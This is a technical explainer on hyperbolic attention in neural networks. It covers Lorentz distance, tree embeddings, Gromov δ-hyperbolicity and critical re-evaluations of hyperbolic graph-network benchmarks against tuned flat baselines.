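# Hyperbolic attention: using Lorentz distance to compare queries and keys in neural networks

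## Attention, hierarchies and hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic attention is a variant of the attention layer, which transformer networks, including today's language models, use to relate one part of an input to another. A standard attention layer compares vectors by their dot product, while a hyperbolic one compares them by distance in hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. The motivation is to represent hierarchies better. Taxonomies, family trees and file systems branch, so the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. The volume of hyperbolic space also grows exponentially with distance from a point, unlike that of the flat space used in standard attention. Gulcehre, Denil and colleagues (2018) designed attention layers to exploit this similarity in *Hyperbolic Attention Networks*. Alvarado (2026) cautions in *What Survives Composition?*, a survey of hyperbolic networks,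 that a good embedding of a tree helps a network only if the network does something useful with it.

### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of attention. Each item in the input, such as a word, is represented by a vector. The layer multiplies that vector by each of three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. To compute the output for one item, the layer compares that item's query with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and uses those weights to average the values. In "the dog lost its collar", a trained layer might give the query for "its" a high score with the key for "dog", so the output for "its" would come mostly from the value for "dog".

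For queries and keys with d components, the two formulas are:

score_j = q·k_j / √d

weight_j = exp(score_j) / Σ_m exp(score_m)

The second is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but scores of 20, 10 and 0 put more than 99.99% of the weight on the first key. This is why the first formula divides by √d. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so a typical raw score has a magnitude of about 8 when d = 64. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to one. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without this scaling, large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish.

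A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The 2017 base model used vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads of 64 dimensions, which together took about as much computation as one full-width head. This Euclidean multihead attention is the baseline that any curved version has to outperform.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same items, as in the sentence about the dog. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of items and the keys and values from another. A translation model uses both. As it writes a German translation of an English sentence, it uses cross-attention to compare queries from the German text with keys from the English.

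The dot product is related to Euclidean distance by ‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2q·k. When all the keys have the same length, ranking them by dot product is the same as ranking them by nearness to the query. When the lengths differ, a longer key can score higher than a nearer one. Switching from the dot product to hyperbolic distance therefore replaces a product with a distance and also replaces flat space with curved space, and a gain could come from either change.

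### Inductive bias

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, so the data alone cannot determine which one is right. Someone who fits a straight line assumes in advance that the underlying process is a line plus noise. This assumption is an inductive bias, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines as something that lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the observed data. A good fit needs few points if the process is close to a line, but otherwise the assumption causes errors that more data of the same kind will not correct.

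A bias can discourage some solutions without ruling them out, though. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) fits the same sort of data with a fifteenth-order polynomial and a penalty on each term that rises with its order. The curve stays nearly straight unless a straight line fits the data poorly. Across three regression problems and a range of sample sizes, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial.

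Using hyperbolic distance in an attention layer gives the network an inductive bias toward trees. This seems closer to what Wilson calls a soft bias than to restricting a model to straight lines, because a small enough region of hyperbolic space is almost flat and a network can keep its vectors there. But Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, warn that hyperbolic geometry has less of an advantage on graphs that are less tree-like, and that imposing it there may worsen performance.

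### Why trees strain flat space

A tree in which every node has b children has b^h nodes at depth h. Suppose we want to place those nodes at a distance from the root proportional to h, with a fixed minimum gap between any two. A ball in d-dimensional Euclidean space has room for only on the order of h^d of them. Since b^h grows exponentially with h, it eventually exceeds this limit for any fixed d.

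In two dimensions, a circle of radius r has circumference 2πr in a flat plane and 2π sinh(√c·r)/√c in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −c, where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. Gulcehre and colleagues omit the division by √c, as does *Hyperbolic Geometry of Complex Networks* (Krioukov, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2010), so their formula is correct only at c = 1. At c = 1 and radius 10, the circumference is about 63 in the flat plane and about 69,000 in the hyperbolic plane.

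Now put a tree with three children per node on these circles, one level per unit of radius, and share out each circle equally among the nodes of its level:

| Depth and radius | Nodes at that depth | Flat arc per node | Hyperbolic arc per node (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 0.00000004 | 0.44 |

Chen and colleagues call the collapse in the flat column Euclidean crowding, and prove that in any fixed flat dimension the smallest separation between nodes at the same level must shrink as the tree deepens. They also describe a resulting trade-off, in which pushing unrelated nodes apart stretches the edges between parents and children, while keeping those edges at their proper length squeezes the unrelated nodes together.

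The hyperbolic column also falls, but slowly, because at c = 1 the circle grows by a factor of about e ≈ 2.7 per unit of radius, while the tree grows by a factor of 3. Krioukov and colleagues show that the two rates match when √c = ln b, where b is the number of children per node, so a tree with three children per node needs c ≈ 1.2. In this sense, they describe trees as "discrete hyperbolic spaces".

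All of this assumes that the space has few dimensions. A flat ball of radius 10 in 64 dimensions, the width of one head in the original transformer, can hold at least 10^64 points spaced at least one unit apart, which is more than the number of nodes in a three-way tree at depth 130. Lack of room is therefore a poor reason to use hyperbolic space in a wide head, though a much better one in a narrow head. This is consistent with the results of Gulcehre and colleagues, whose graph experiments used heads of four units, and who found the benefit most prominent in relatively small models.

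### The path through the parent

Flat space also cannot preserve the distances in a branching tree, however many dimensions it has. Take a centre joined to three leaves by edges of length 1. In the tree, any two leaves are 2 apart, because the path between them runs through the centre. In flat space, two points at distance 1 from the centre are 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three leaves cannot all be opposite one another. The best arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart, which leaves each pair √3 ≈ 1.73 apart, 13% too close. Enlarging the figure does not help, because its proportions stay the same.

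In hyperbolic space drawing it larger does help. With c = 1 and edges of length 1 the leaves are about 11% too close; with edges of length 10 the shortfall is 1.4%. The reason is a formula for the distance D between two points at radii r and s, in directions that differ by an angle θ. Once both radii are large,

D ≈ r + s + (2/√c) ln sin(θ/2).

The last term is zero or negative and does not depend on the radii. As the points move outward, it becomes negligible relative to r + s, so D approaches r + s, the length of a trip back to the root and out again. In *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018) identify this as the key property that tree embeddings exploit, and note that it holds however small the angle is, if the points are far enough out.

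### Sarkar's embedding

Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, proved a precise version of that property. The distortion of an embedding is the largest factor by which it stretches any distance, multiplied by the largest factor by which it shrinks any. A perfect copy has distortion 1, even at a different scale. Sarkar proved that for any finite tree and any ε > 0, one can multiply all the edge lengths by a single constant and then place the nodes in the hyperbolic plane with distortion at most 1 + ε. Flat space does not allow this for every tree, whatever its number of dimensions, as the three leaves show.

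The construction places the root at any point and gives each child a wedge-shaped region, leaving gaps between the wedges. It places each child inside its wedge, at exactly the scaled edge length from the root. At each child, it opens new wedges for the grandchildren that don't overlap the wedge pointing back to the parent, and it repeats this down the tree. If the edges are long enough, all of a child's descendants stay inside that child's wedge, so separate branches never meet.

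Every edge then has the right length, and errors arise only where a path turns at a node, because the shortest route cuts the corner. If the gap between wedges is an angle of 2β, cutting one corner shortens the path by at most ν = −(2/√c) ln tan(β/2). Lengthening the edges leaves ν unchanged, so the error becomes a smaller share of the path. Edges longer than ν(1 + ε)/ε suffice.

The scaling makes distances in the embedding large. With three children per node, gaps of 45 degrees and c = 1, ν is about 3.2, and keeping distortion to at most 10% requires edges about 36 units long. A leaf at depth ten then lies more than 300 units from the root. De Sa and colleagues show that representing a distance of x takes roughly x bits of precision in hyperbolic space, compared with about log x in flat space. Their two-dimensional embedding of WordNet, a database of English words arranged from general to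 specific, needed almost 500 bits per number. With ten dimensions, it needed 32. The number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of the number of children, so a long chain needs more precision than a bushy hierarchy. More recently, in *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) address the problem of keeping distortion low on the graphics processors that train neural networks.

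### What curvature and radius mean

Curvature sets the distance at which the extra room appears. Hyperbolic space is nearly flat close to any point. At c = 1, a circle of radius 0.1 is only 0.17% longer than its flat counterpart. The relative difference depends on the product √c·r, so a larger c makes the exponential growth begin at a smaller radius. As c approaches 0, that radius grows without bound.

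Curvature and scale therefore adjust the same thing. Making every edge ten times longer has the same effect on the shape of an embedding as keeping the edge lengths fixed and making c a hundred times larger. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) states Sarkar's result in terms of curvature, for any number of dimensions, with a condition on the curvature that guarantees the gaps between branches. As Alvarado stresses, this means that a network whose vectors all have small √c·r is working in almost flat space, whatever value c is set to.

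A point's radius is its hyperbolic distance from a chosen origin. If the root of a tree is placed at the origin, radius corresponds to depth and direction to branch, so general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones far out. The angle θ between two distant points also indicates how far from the root their common ancestor lies. In a tree, if two nodes have depths r and s and are a distance D apart, their paths from the root split at depth exactly (r + s − D)/2. In hyperbolic space of curvature −c, with r and s as the points' radii, the same quantity tends to −ln sin(θ/2)/√c as the radii grow, so a narrower angle corresponds to a later split. For example, at c = 1, two points at radius 10 and one degree apart are 10.5 units from each other, as if their paths had split at depth 4.7, whereas in flat space they would be 0.17 units apart.

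A point's radius, its distance from the origin, does not always indicate its depth in a hierarchy. Hyperbolic space has no natural centre, so shifting an entire embedding can change the points' radii while preserving every distance between them. A loss that depends only on those distances therefore cannot determine which point is the root. Radius tracks generality only if the data, the training objective or the construction places general items near the origin.

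### Ancestry has a direction

Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself express a one-way relation such as "a dog is an animal". Early hyperbolic embeddings handled this with a hand-designed score that included a term for the difference in radius. The symmetry is less of a problem in attention, where each item's query and key come from different matrices, so "dog" can give "animal" a high weight without the reverse being true. The direction of the relation then comes from the learned matrices rather than the geometry.

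Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, put direction into the geometry itself. An entailment cone is a region attached to a concept in which its more specific descendants are meant to lie. The cone has its tip at the concept and opens away from the origin. To test whether y descends from x, one takes the angle at x between the outward direction and the direction to y, and checks that it is no larger than the cone's half-angle. Written in terms of radius, at c = 1, their half-angle is

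ψ = arcsin(2K / sinh r),

where K is a constant that sets the overall width. With K = 0.1 the half-angle is about 10 degrees at radius 1 and about 1 degree at radius 3, so specific concepts get narrow cones.

The cones have this shape because they must nest. If y lies in the cone of x, the whole cone of y must lie in it too. Otherwise a poodle could be a dog, and a dog an animal, without a poodle being an animal. Ganea and colleagues prove that nesting limits how wide a cone can be at each radius, and they use the widest cone allowed. As a result, no cone exists at the origin or just around it. A root there would need a cone covering the entire space, but nesting rules out any half-angle above 90 degrees.

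### Two places to put the curvature

An attention layer uses geometry in two steps, which Gulcehre and colleagues call matching and aggregation. Matching compares a query with the keys to get weights, and aggregation uses those weights to average the values. Hyperbolic matching replaces the dot product with a hyperbolic distance, so that nearer keys get larger weights. The distance is usually the Lorentz distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two points on a surface called the hyperboloid. Hyperbolic aggregation treats the values as points in hyperbolic space too. A weighted sum of points on the hyperboloid is generally not on the surface, so this step needs a different kind of mean, and more than one is available.

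An attention layer can use different geometries to compare queries with keys and to average the values, because the attention weights are plain numbers whatever geometry produced them. Gulcehre and colleagues used hyperbolic geometry for both steps. *AgForce Enables Antigen-conditioned Generative Antibody Design* (2026) describes a cross-attention layer that uses it only for the comparison. The layer places queries from the antibody's binding loops and keys from the target site on the hyperboloid to compare them, then averages the values with an ordinary weighted sum in flat space.

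## Checking whether the data have a usable hierarchy

Comparing queries and keys by hyperbolic distance makes sense only if the items they represent form something like a tree and the task depends on the items' positions in it. Researchers have often checked the first condition with a single number, Gromov's δ-hyperbolicity, and assumed the second.

### Gromov's δ-hyperbolicity

δ measures how far the distances in a dataset depart from those of a tree. Take any four points w, x, y and z, pair them off in the three possible ways, and add the two distances each time:

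d(w,x) + d(y,z)

d(w,y) + d(x,z)

d(w,z) + d(x,y)

The δ of these four points is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. The δ of the whole dataset is the largest δ of any four of its points. In a graph, distance means the number of edges on the shortest path.

In a small example tree, an edge joins two parents, w and x are the children of one parent, and y and z are the children of the other. Siblings are 2 apart and all other pairs of children are 3 apart, so the sums are 4, 6 and 6. The two largest must be equal because each includes the middle edge twice and every outer edge once, so δ = 0. A similar argument gives δ = 0 for any four points in any tree.

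In a four-cycle, neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. The sums are 4, 2 and 2, so δ = 1. Larger rings are less tree-like, and a ring of 40 nodes has δ = 10.

A low δ does not mean that the data need hyperbolic space. A chain of nodes has δ = 0 but fits perfectly on a straight line. A graph in which every node has an edge to every other also has δ = 0, since all three sums equal 2 for any four nodes, yet it has no hierarchy. δ is the worst case over all sets of four nodes, so a single four-cycle raises the δ of a million-node tree from 0 to 1. δ also can't exceed half the longest distance in the graph, so a δ of 4 is the maximum possible in a graph 8 edges across but a small departure from a tree in one 100 edges across.

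Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, add that δ is 0 for every tree, however many children its nodes have. They suggest Ollivier–Ricci curvature as a finer measure, which assigns a value to each edge by comparing the neighbourhoods at its two ends. Their more basic objection is that both measures ignore the node features and labels that graph datasets usually include.

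Published values of δ are not always reliable either. A graph of 3,000 nodes contains more than three trillion sets of four nodes, so researchers often approximate δ. Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope*, computed it exactly for five standard benchmarks. They found a δ of 2 for Airport, a network of flight routes, and 4 for Cora, a citation network. Other papers list 1 for Airport, and Chen and colleagues give Cora a δ of 11 in their results table and 5 in their discussion. Because δ is the highest value across all the sets, checking only a sample can underestimate it but not overestimate it. Sampling might therefore explain the lower value for Airport but not the higher ones for Cora.

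### Poincaré embeddings of WordNet

The best-known evidence for hyperbolic geometry comes from the nouns in WordNet. Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, trained a vector for each of 82,115 nouns so that a noun such as "dog" would lie closer to its ancestors, such as "animal", than to unrelated nouns. They used the Poincaré ball, a set of coordinates that represents hyperbolic space as the inside of a ball of radius 1.

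The data contained 743,241 pairs, each linking a noun to a direct or indirect ancestor. To test link prediction, Nickel and Kiela hid some of the pairs during training, then ranked each hidden ancestor among unrelated nouns by distance. Their main score, mean average precision, is 1 when every true relation ranks ahead of every false one. In five dimensions, it was 0.825 for Poincaré embeddings and 0.024 for Euclidean embeddings. The hidden ancestor ranked about 6th on average with Poincaré embeddings and about 3,300th with Euclidean embeddings.

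This test is easier than predicting entirely new facts, because a hidden pair often follows from the others. If the training data link "dog" to "mammal" and "mammal" to "animal", then "dog" must also link to "animal". Scores also improved without curvature. A flat model with one extra learned vector, which shifts every noun relative to its ancestors, scored 0.545 in five dimensions, but it required specifying which noun in each pair was the ancestor.

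The flat baseline was also much weaker than it should have been in higher dimensions. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran a related test called reconstruction, in which the model sees every pair during training and the distances must then reproduce them. The table gives mean average precision in percent:

| Dimensions | Flat, original | Flat, rerun | Poincaré, rerun |
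|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 85.6 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 88.7 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 89.3 |

Nickel and Kiela told users of their code that a form of regularisation had hurt the original flat results. Bansal and Benton suspect that it kept the flat vectors inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that the Poincaré ball requires but flat space does not. When they imposed the same limit, their scores fell close to the original ones. In 100 dimensions, the score was 11.2% with a maximum vector length of 1, 38.3% with a maximum of 2, and 92.3% with a maximum of 5, which was about the same as with no limit.

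Bansal and Benton did not rerun link prediction because the code and data splits were unavailable. The flat score of 0.024 is probably about right, since lifting the limit barely changed reconstruction in five dimensions. The flat link prediction score of 0.490 in 200 dimensions, compared with 0.855 for the Poincaré embeddings, is more doubtful.

In reconstruction, flat space matched hyperbolic space somewhere between 20 and 50 dimensions. The attention heads of the original transformer had 64 dimensions. Nickel and Kiela saw a similar pattern in scientific co-authorship networks. On the GrQc network, link prediction scores in 10 dimensions were 0.660 for hyperbolic space and 0.438 for flat space, but in 100 dimensions they were 0.697 and 0.683. On HepPh, flat space scored slightly higher from 20 dimensions upwards.

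### How crowding depends on dimension

The crowding theorem of Chen and colleagues helps explain why the number of dimensions matters so much. Suppose a tree has b children per node, and an embedding in d flat dimensions keeps all the nodes at depth h within a distance R of the root. The smallest gap s between any two nodes at that depth then satisfies

s ≤ 4R · b^(−h/d).

We can prove this by placing a ball of radius s/2 around each of the b^h nodes. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + s/2 ≤ 2R. Comparing volumes gives b^h (s/2)^d ≤ (2R)^d, which rearranges to the formula.

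With three children per node, h = 10 and R = 10, the gap can be at most 0.16 in two dimensions and 4.4 in five. In 64 dimensions, flat space has ample room for such a tree, and the formula puts no practical limit on the gap.

Chen and colleagues also argue that crowding harms generalisation. If a model predicts a link whenever two nodes are closer than some threshold, its margin depends on the gap between the farthest linked pair and the nearest unlinked pair. Standard upper bounds on test error loosen as this margin shrinks. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a looser bound does not imply a larger error, and they treat flat and hyperbolic models as equally complex.

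Chen and colleagues tested the idea by adding a single hyperbolic layer to the end of GAT, a flat graph network. They scored link prediction by ROC AUC, the percentage of the time that a true link outranks a false one, so guessing scores 50. The extra layer raised the score from 89.9 to 97.5 on Disease, a tree-shaped network of disease transmission, and lowered it from 97.2 to 95.2 on Citeseer, a less tree-like citation network. These results fit the theory, but the comparison did not include a flat model that ignores the graph and uses only each node's features. In other studies, such a model scored more than 98 on Disease.

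### What node features can do alone

Katsman and Gilbert tested this kind of features-only model on these benchmarks, where every node has a feature vector. A graph network combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours, but they used a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that processes each node separately.

Katsman and Gilbert began with the public code for HGCN, a hyperbolic graph network that Chami and colleagues published in 2019, because several later papers had reused its experimental setup. Two lines in that code forced the flat perceptron's vectors into a ball of radius 1, the same restriction that Bansal and Benton suspected in the WordNet experiments. Katsman and Gilbert removed those lines, made a small change for numerical stability, tuned the perceptron, and ran it five times on each task.

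The datasets were Disease, Disease-M (a related tree), and Airport. The tasks were link prediction and node classification, which assigns each node to one of several classes. The table gives ROC AUC for link prediction and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for node classification. Both scores are out of 100.

| Task | Features only, original | Features only, corrected | Best hyperbolic model |
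|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, links | 72.6 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Disease-M, links | 55.3 | 99.1 | 78.1 |
| Airport, links | 89.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Airport, classes | 68.6 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| Disease, classes | 28.8 | 80.3 | 96.0 |

Katsman and Gilbert conclude that a simple Euclidean model matches or beats the hyperbolic ones on most of these tasks. More precisely, the corrected perceptron equalled or beat the best hyperbolic model on two tasks, came within 1.5 points of it on two more, and was far behind on Disease classification. On each Airport task, only one hyperbolic model beat it. The Disease-M result is less informative because only two hyperbolic models had published scores for it.

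Katsman and Gilbert's table shows that these tasks barely require the graph. It is not a matched comparison of flat and hyperbolic graph networks, because they reran only the perceptron and copied the other models' scores from earlier papers.

They also question how hyperbolic graph networks use the theory. Sarkar's theorem concerns placing a tree's nodes according to their distances in the tree. HGCN and its successors instead start by mapping each node's features into hyperbolic space, and the features need not form a hierarchy. Two large airports on different continents can have very similar features and still be far apart in the network.

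To find a case where the graph does matter, Katsman and Gilbert built a tree of 1,111 nodes, with ten children per parent, and gave each node random features unrelated to the tree. On link prediction, the features-only perceptron scored 54.4 and a flat graph network 55.5, both close to guessing. HyboNet, a network that computes entirely on the hyperboloid, scored 68.4. They then mixed each parent's features into its children's. Once the parent's features had a weight of 0.4 or more, the perceptron solved the task almost perfectly without seeing the graph.

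Better tuning of flat models did not remove every hyperbolic advantage. Katsman and Gilbert retuned 32-dimensional flat models on WN18RR, a set of relations drawn from WordNet. The best flat score rose from 0.463 to 0.466, while the best hyperbolic model scored 0.472. Two-thirds of the gap remained, though they say the retuning closed it considerably.

### Whether the task uses the hierarchy

Naddeo and colleagues ran the matched comparison that was missing. They gave every model the same tuning budget and averaged the results over ten data splits. For node classification, they also fixed errors in the Disease splits and a data leak in Airport. The table shows their results, with ROC AUC for links and a version of F1 that weights all classes equally:

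| Dataset (exact δ) | Links: features only | Links: best flat graph network | Links: best hyperbolic network | Classes: best flat graph network | Classes: best hyperbolic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (0) | 98.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Airport (2) | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Cora (4) | 90.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Pubmed (4.5) | 94.5 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
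| Citeseer (6.5) | 91.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 63.3 |

Hyperbolic networks beat flat graph networks at predicting links in the two most tree-like graphs, but by much less than earlier papers suggested. In the scores that Katsman and Gilbert copied, the best flat graph network trailed HyboNet by 27 points at predicting links in Disease. With equal tuning, the gap was under 5 points, and the features-only model still did as well as HyboNet. In classification, hyperbolic networks had no clear advantage on any dataset. Their one-point lead on Disease is small compared with the variation between splits.

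Naddeo and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to what each one requires. To predict links from distances, a model needs vectors that roughly preserve the graph's distances. Linked nodes are 1 apart in the graph and unlinked nodes are at least 2 apart, so if the embedding's distortion is below 2, some distance threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Classification only requires the model to separate the classes, and the classes in these benchmarks have no distances between them. The researchers found that none of the models trained for classification had learned vectors that preserved the graph's distances well.

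The researchers tested this explanation by training networks to predict the number of edges between pairs of nodes. On a tree of 781 nodes, the hyperbolic networks were much more accurate in low dimensions, but the flat ones were about as accurate by 128 dimensions. On a square grid of similar size, the flat networks did better throughout. The researchers then shuffled the target distances among the pairs in the tree, which left the graph and its δ of 0 unchanged. All the models then performed about equally, so the hyperbolic networks' earlier advantage had depended on the targets matching the tree.

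Adding dimensions did not always close the gap. When the networks predicted each node's distance from the root of another tree, HyboNet's average error in three dimensions was 0.17, and the best flat network's was 0.51. With up to 128 dimensions, the errors were 0.07 and 0.21.

The features-only model may also do well on Disease links because the test hides edges from a tree. Each edge in a tree is the only connection between the two sides it joins, so hiding edges breaks the tree into pieces and leaves a graph network with less structure to use. When Naddeo and colleagues added noise to the features in Disease and Airport, the graph networks overtook the features-only model and HyboNet held up best, so geometry did matter in these graphs once the features were less informative.

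In the matched comparison by Naddeo and colleagues, hyperbolic models had an advantage on Cora and Pubmed of less than half a point in link prediction and none in node classification. *Intrinsic Lorentz Neural Network* (2026) still describes Airport, Cora and Pubmed as "an ideal testbed" for hyperbolic networks. The comparison did not include transformers, so it does not show how hyperbolic attention performs on these graphs.

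### A procedure for new data

The first step is to define the relation that forms the hierarchy by stating what the nodes are and what makes one the parent of another. For an attention layer, the relation has to hold between items that the layer compares. In cross-attention, the queries and keys must therefore belong to the same tree, as products and their categories would. The task should also depend on the relation. Even then, a trained model may not use the geometry. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) found in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* that three families of hyperbolic image–text models kept their vectors where the space is almost flat.

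The next step is to measure the relation, reporting δ alongside the longest distance in the graph. δ alone cannot distinguish a chain from a bushy hierarchy, so the tree's depth and the number of children per node also matter. If the data come without a graph, δ will depend on how one defines distance between items. Chen and colleagues note that no principled threshold for δ exists yet, so δ alone is not enough to choose the geometry. A more direct check is to embed the known distances in flat and hyperbolic space, using as many dimensions as one attention head will have, and compare the distortion.

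The next step is to run a features-only baseline, as Katsman and Gilbert recommend, and tune it as carefully as the hyperbolic model. No leftover code should confine the flat vectors to a unit ball. In a network with attention, a comparable test is to give every key the same weight and retrain. If performance hardly falls, the task does not need the comparison between queries and keys, so it cannot be used to find out which geometry improves that comparison.

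The final check is to train the flat and hyperbolic versions at several widths, including the one planned for the real model, to see whether low dimension matters. A narrow representation is valuable if the system must store vectors for millions of items or has too little data to train a wide one. If the flat version performs as well as the hyperbolic one at a practical width, widening it is probably simpler than changing the geometry.

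## Placing queries and keys on the hyperboloid

An attention layer computes queries and keys as Euclidean vectors, so it has to map each one to a point in hyperbolic space before it can compare them by hyperbolic distance. Several maps do this, and they can place the same vector at very different distances from the origin. That distance matters because points near the origin get almost no benefit from the curvature, while points far from it are hard to handle in floating-point arithmetic.

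### The hyperboloid and its distance

The Lorentz model describes a point in d-dimensional hyperbolic space with d + 1 numbers: a time coordinate x₀ and d space coordinates. The names come from special relativity. The Lorentz inner product is the usual dot product of the space coordinates minus the product of the time coordinates:

⟨q,k⟩ = q₁k₁ + … + q_d k_d − q₀k₀

The hyperboloid is the set of points with ⟨x,x⟩ = −1/c and x₀ > 0. With two space coordinates it looks like a bowl that opens upwards. The lowest point of the bowl, where x₀ = 1/√c and the space coordinates are 0, serves as the origin. The Lorentz distance between two points is

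D(q,k) = arcosh(−c⟨q,k⟩)/√c,

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. The quantity −c⟨q,k⟩ equals 1 when the two points coincide and exceeds 1 otherwise.

Let c = 1, and let q have space coordinates (2, 2) and k have (2, −2). Each time coordinate must satisfy 4 + 4 − x₀² = −1, so both are 3. Then ⟨q,k⟩ = 4 − 4 − 9 = −9, and the distance is arcosh 9 ≈ 2.89. The inner product of either point with the origin is −3, so both have radius arcosh 3 ≈ 1.76. The hyperbolic distance is greater than the 2.49 between two points at that radius in perpendicular directions in a flat plane, but less than the 3.53 between them in a tree, where the path runs through the root.

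At c = 1, a point at radius r has time coordinate cosh r, and its space coordinates are sinh r times a unit vector that gives its direction. For two points at radii r and s whose directions differ by an angle θ, this gives

−⟨q,k⟩ = cosh r cosh s − sinh r sinh s cos θ.

When both radii are large, this gives the approximation in the first section, D ≈ r + s + 2 ln sin(θ/2). A program can compute all the inner products at once by flipping the sign of every key's time coordinate and running a standard matrix multiplication.

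Two other sets of coordinates describe the same space. At c = 1, dividing the space coordinates by 1 + x₀ gives the Poincaré coordinates, and dividing them by x₀ gives the Klein coordinates. The point q above becomes (0.5, 0.5) in Poincaré coordinates and (0.67, 0.67) in Klein coordinates. Both sets fill a ball of radius 1, and distant points lie close to its edge. At radius 10, for example, a point's Poincaré coordinates have norm 0.99991. Klein coordinates are useful mainly for averaging. To return from Klein coordinates x to the hyperboloid, one divides (1, x) by √(1 − ‖x‖²), with the time coordinate first. Gulcehre and colleagues print this formula without the square, which is an error.

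### Three ways onto the surface

The simplest map, the lift, keeps the flat vector v as the space coordinates and computes the time coordinate that puts the point on the surface, x₀ = √(1/c + ‖v‖²). A vector of norm n lands at radius arsinh(√c·n)/√c, where arsinh is the inverse of sinh. For large n at c = 1, the radius is close to ln(2n).

The exponential map at the origin sends v to the point reached by moving from the origin along the surface in the direction of v for a distance n, the length of v. At c = 1, this point has time coordinate cosh n, space coordinates sinh n · v/n, and radius n.

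Gulcehre and colleagues used a third map, which they call pseudo-polar. The network outputs d + 1 numbers for each point. One is the radius r, and the other d, scaled to length 1, give the direction u. The point then has time coordinate cosh r and space coordinates sinh r · u. This is the exponential map except that the radius is a separate output, so the network can move a point outwards without changing the numbers that set its direction.

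The table compares the lift and the exponential map at c = 1:

| Norm of the vector | Radius under the lift | Time coordinate under the lift | Radius under the exponential map | Time coordinate under the exponential map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0998 | 1.005 | 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 2.78 | 8.06 | 8 | 1,490 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 100.005 | 100 | about 10⁴³ |

The two maps barely differ for short vectors. The row for norm 8 is the most relevant to attention, because a vector of 64 independent components with mean 0 and variance 1 has a norm of about 8. In the last row, the exponential map's value is too large for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, whose largest number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so in practice the map needs a limit or a scaling factor on its input.

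Gulcehre and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the radius grows only logarithmically without the exponential factor. They also trained English–German translation models with pseudo-polar coordinates and with what they call Weierstrass coordinates, which appear to be the lift. They scored the models by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. In a tiny model, pseudo-polar coordinates scored 18.0, while Weierstrass coordinates and flat attention both scored 17.3. In a model of standard size, pseudo-polar coordinates scored 27.5 and Weierstrass coordinates 27.4, and the best large model did not use pseudo-polar coordinates. Those comparisons used sigmoid weights, which treat each key separately, and the paper gives no variation between runs. On graphs, the learned radii were larger for graphs of 400 nodes than for graphs of 100, so the network made some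 use of the freedom to move points outwards.

### What the logarithm costs

At c = 1, the lift sends all vectors of norm n to a circle (or sphere) of radius arsinh n. In two dimensions, its circumference is 2π sinh(arsinh n) = 2πn, the same as in the flat plane. The circumference grows exponentially with the radius only because the lift shortens the radius. To use this exponentially growing space, the network has to produce vectors whose norms also grow exponentially with the radius, from 74 at radius 5 to 11,013 at radius 10.

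Each extra unit of radius multiplies the required norm by about e (2.7). Adding 1 to the norm therefore moves a point outwards less when the vector is longer, by about 0.12 at norm 8 and 0.01 at norm 100.

In *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks*, Van der Klis, Chávez Torres and colleagues (2026) proved this for the standard Lorentz linear layer, which dates from 2022. The layer multiplies a point's coordinates by a weight matrix to get new space coordinates, then lifts the result onto the hyperboloid. If each training step changes the weights by at most a fixed amount, the weights and the norm of the output grow at most linearly with the number of steps, so the radius grows at most logarithmically.

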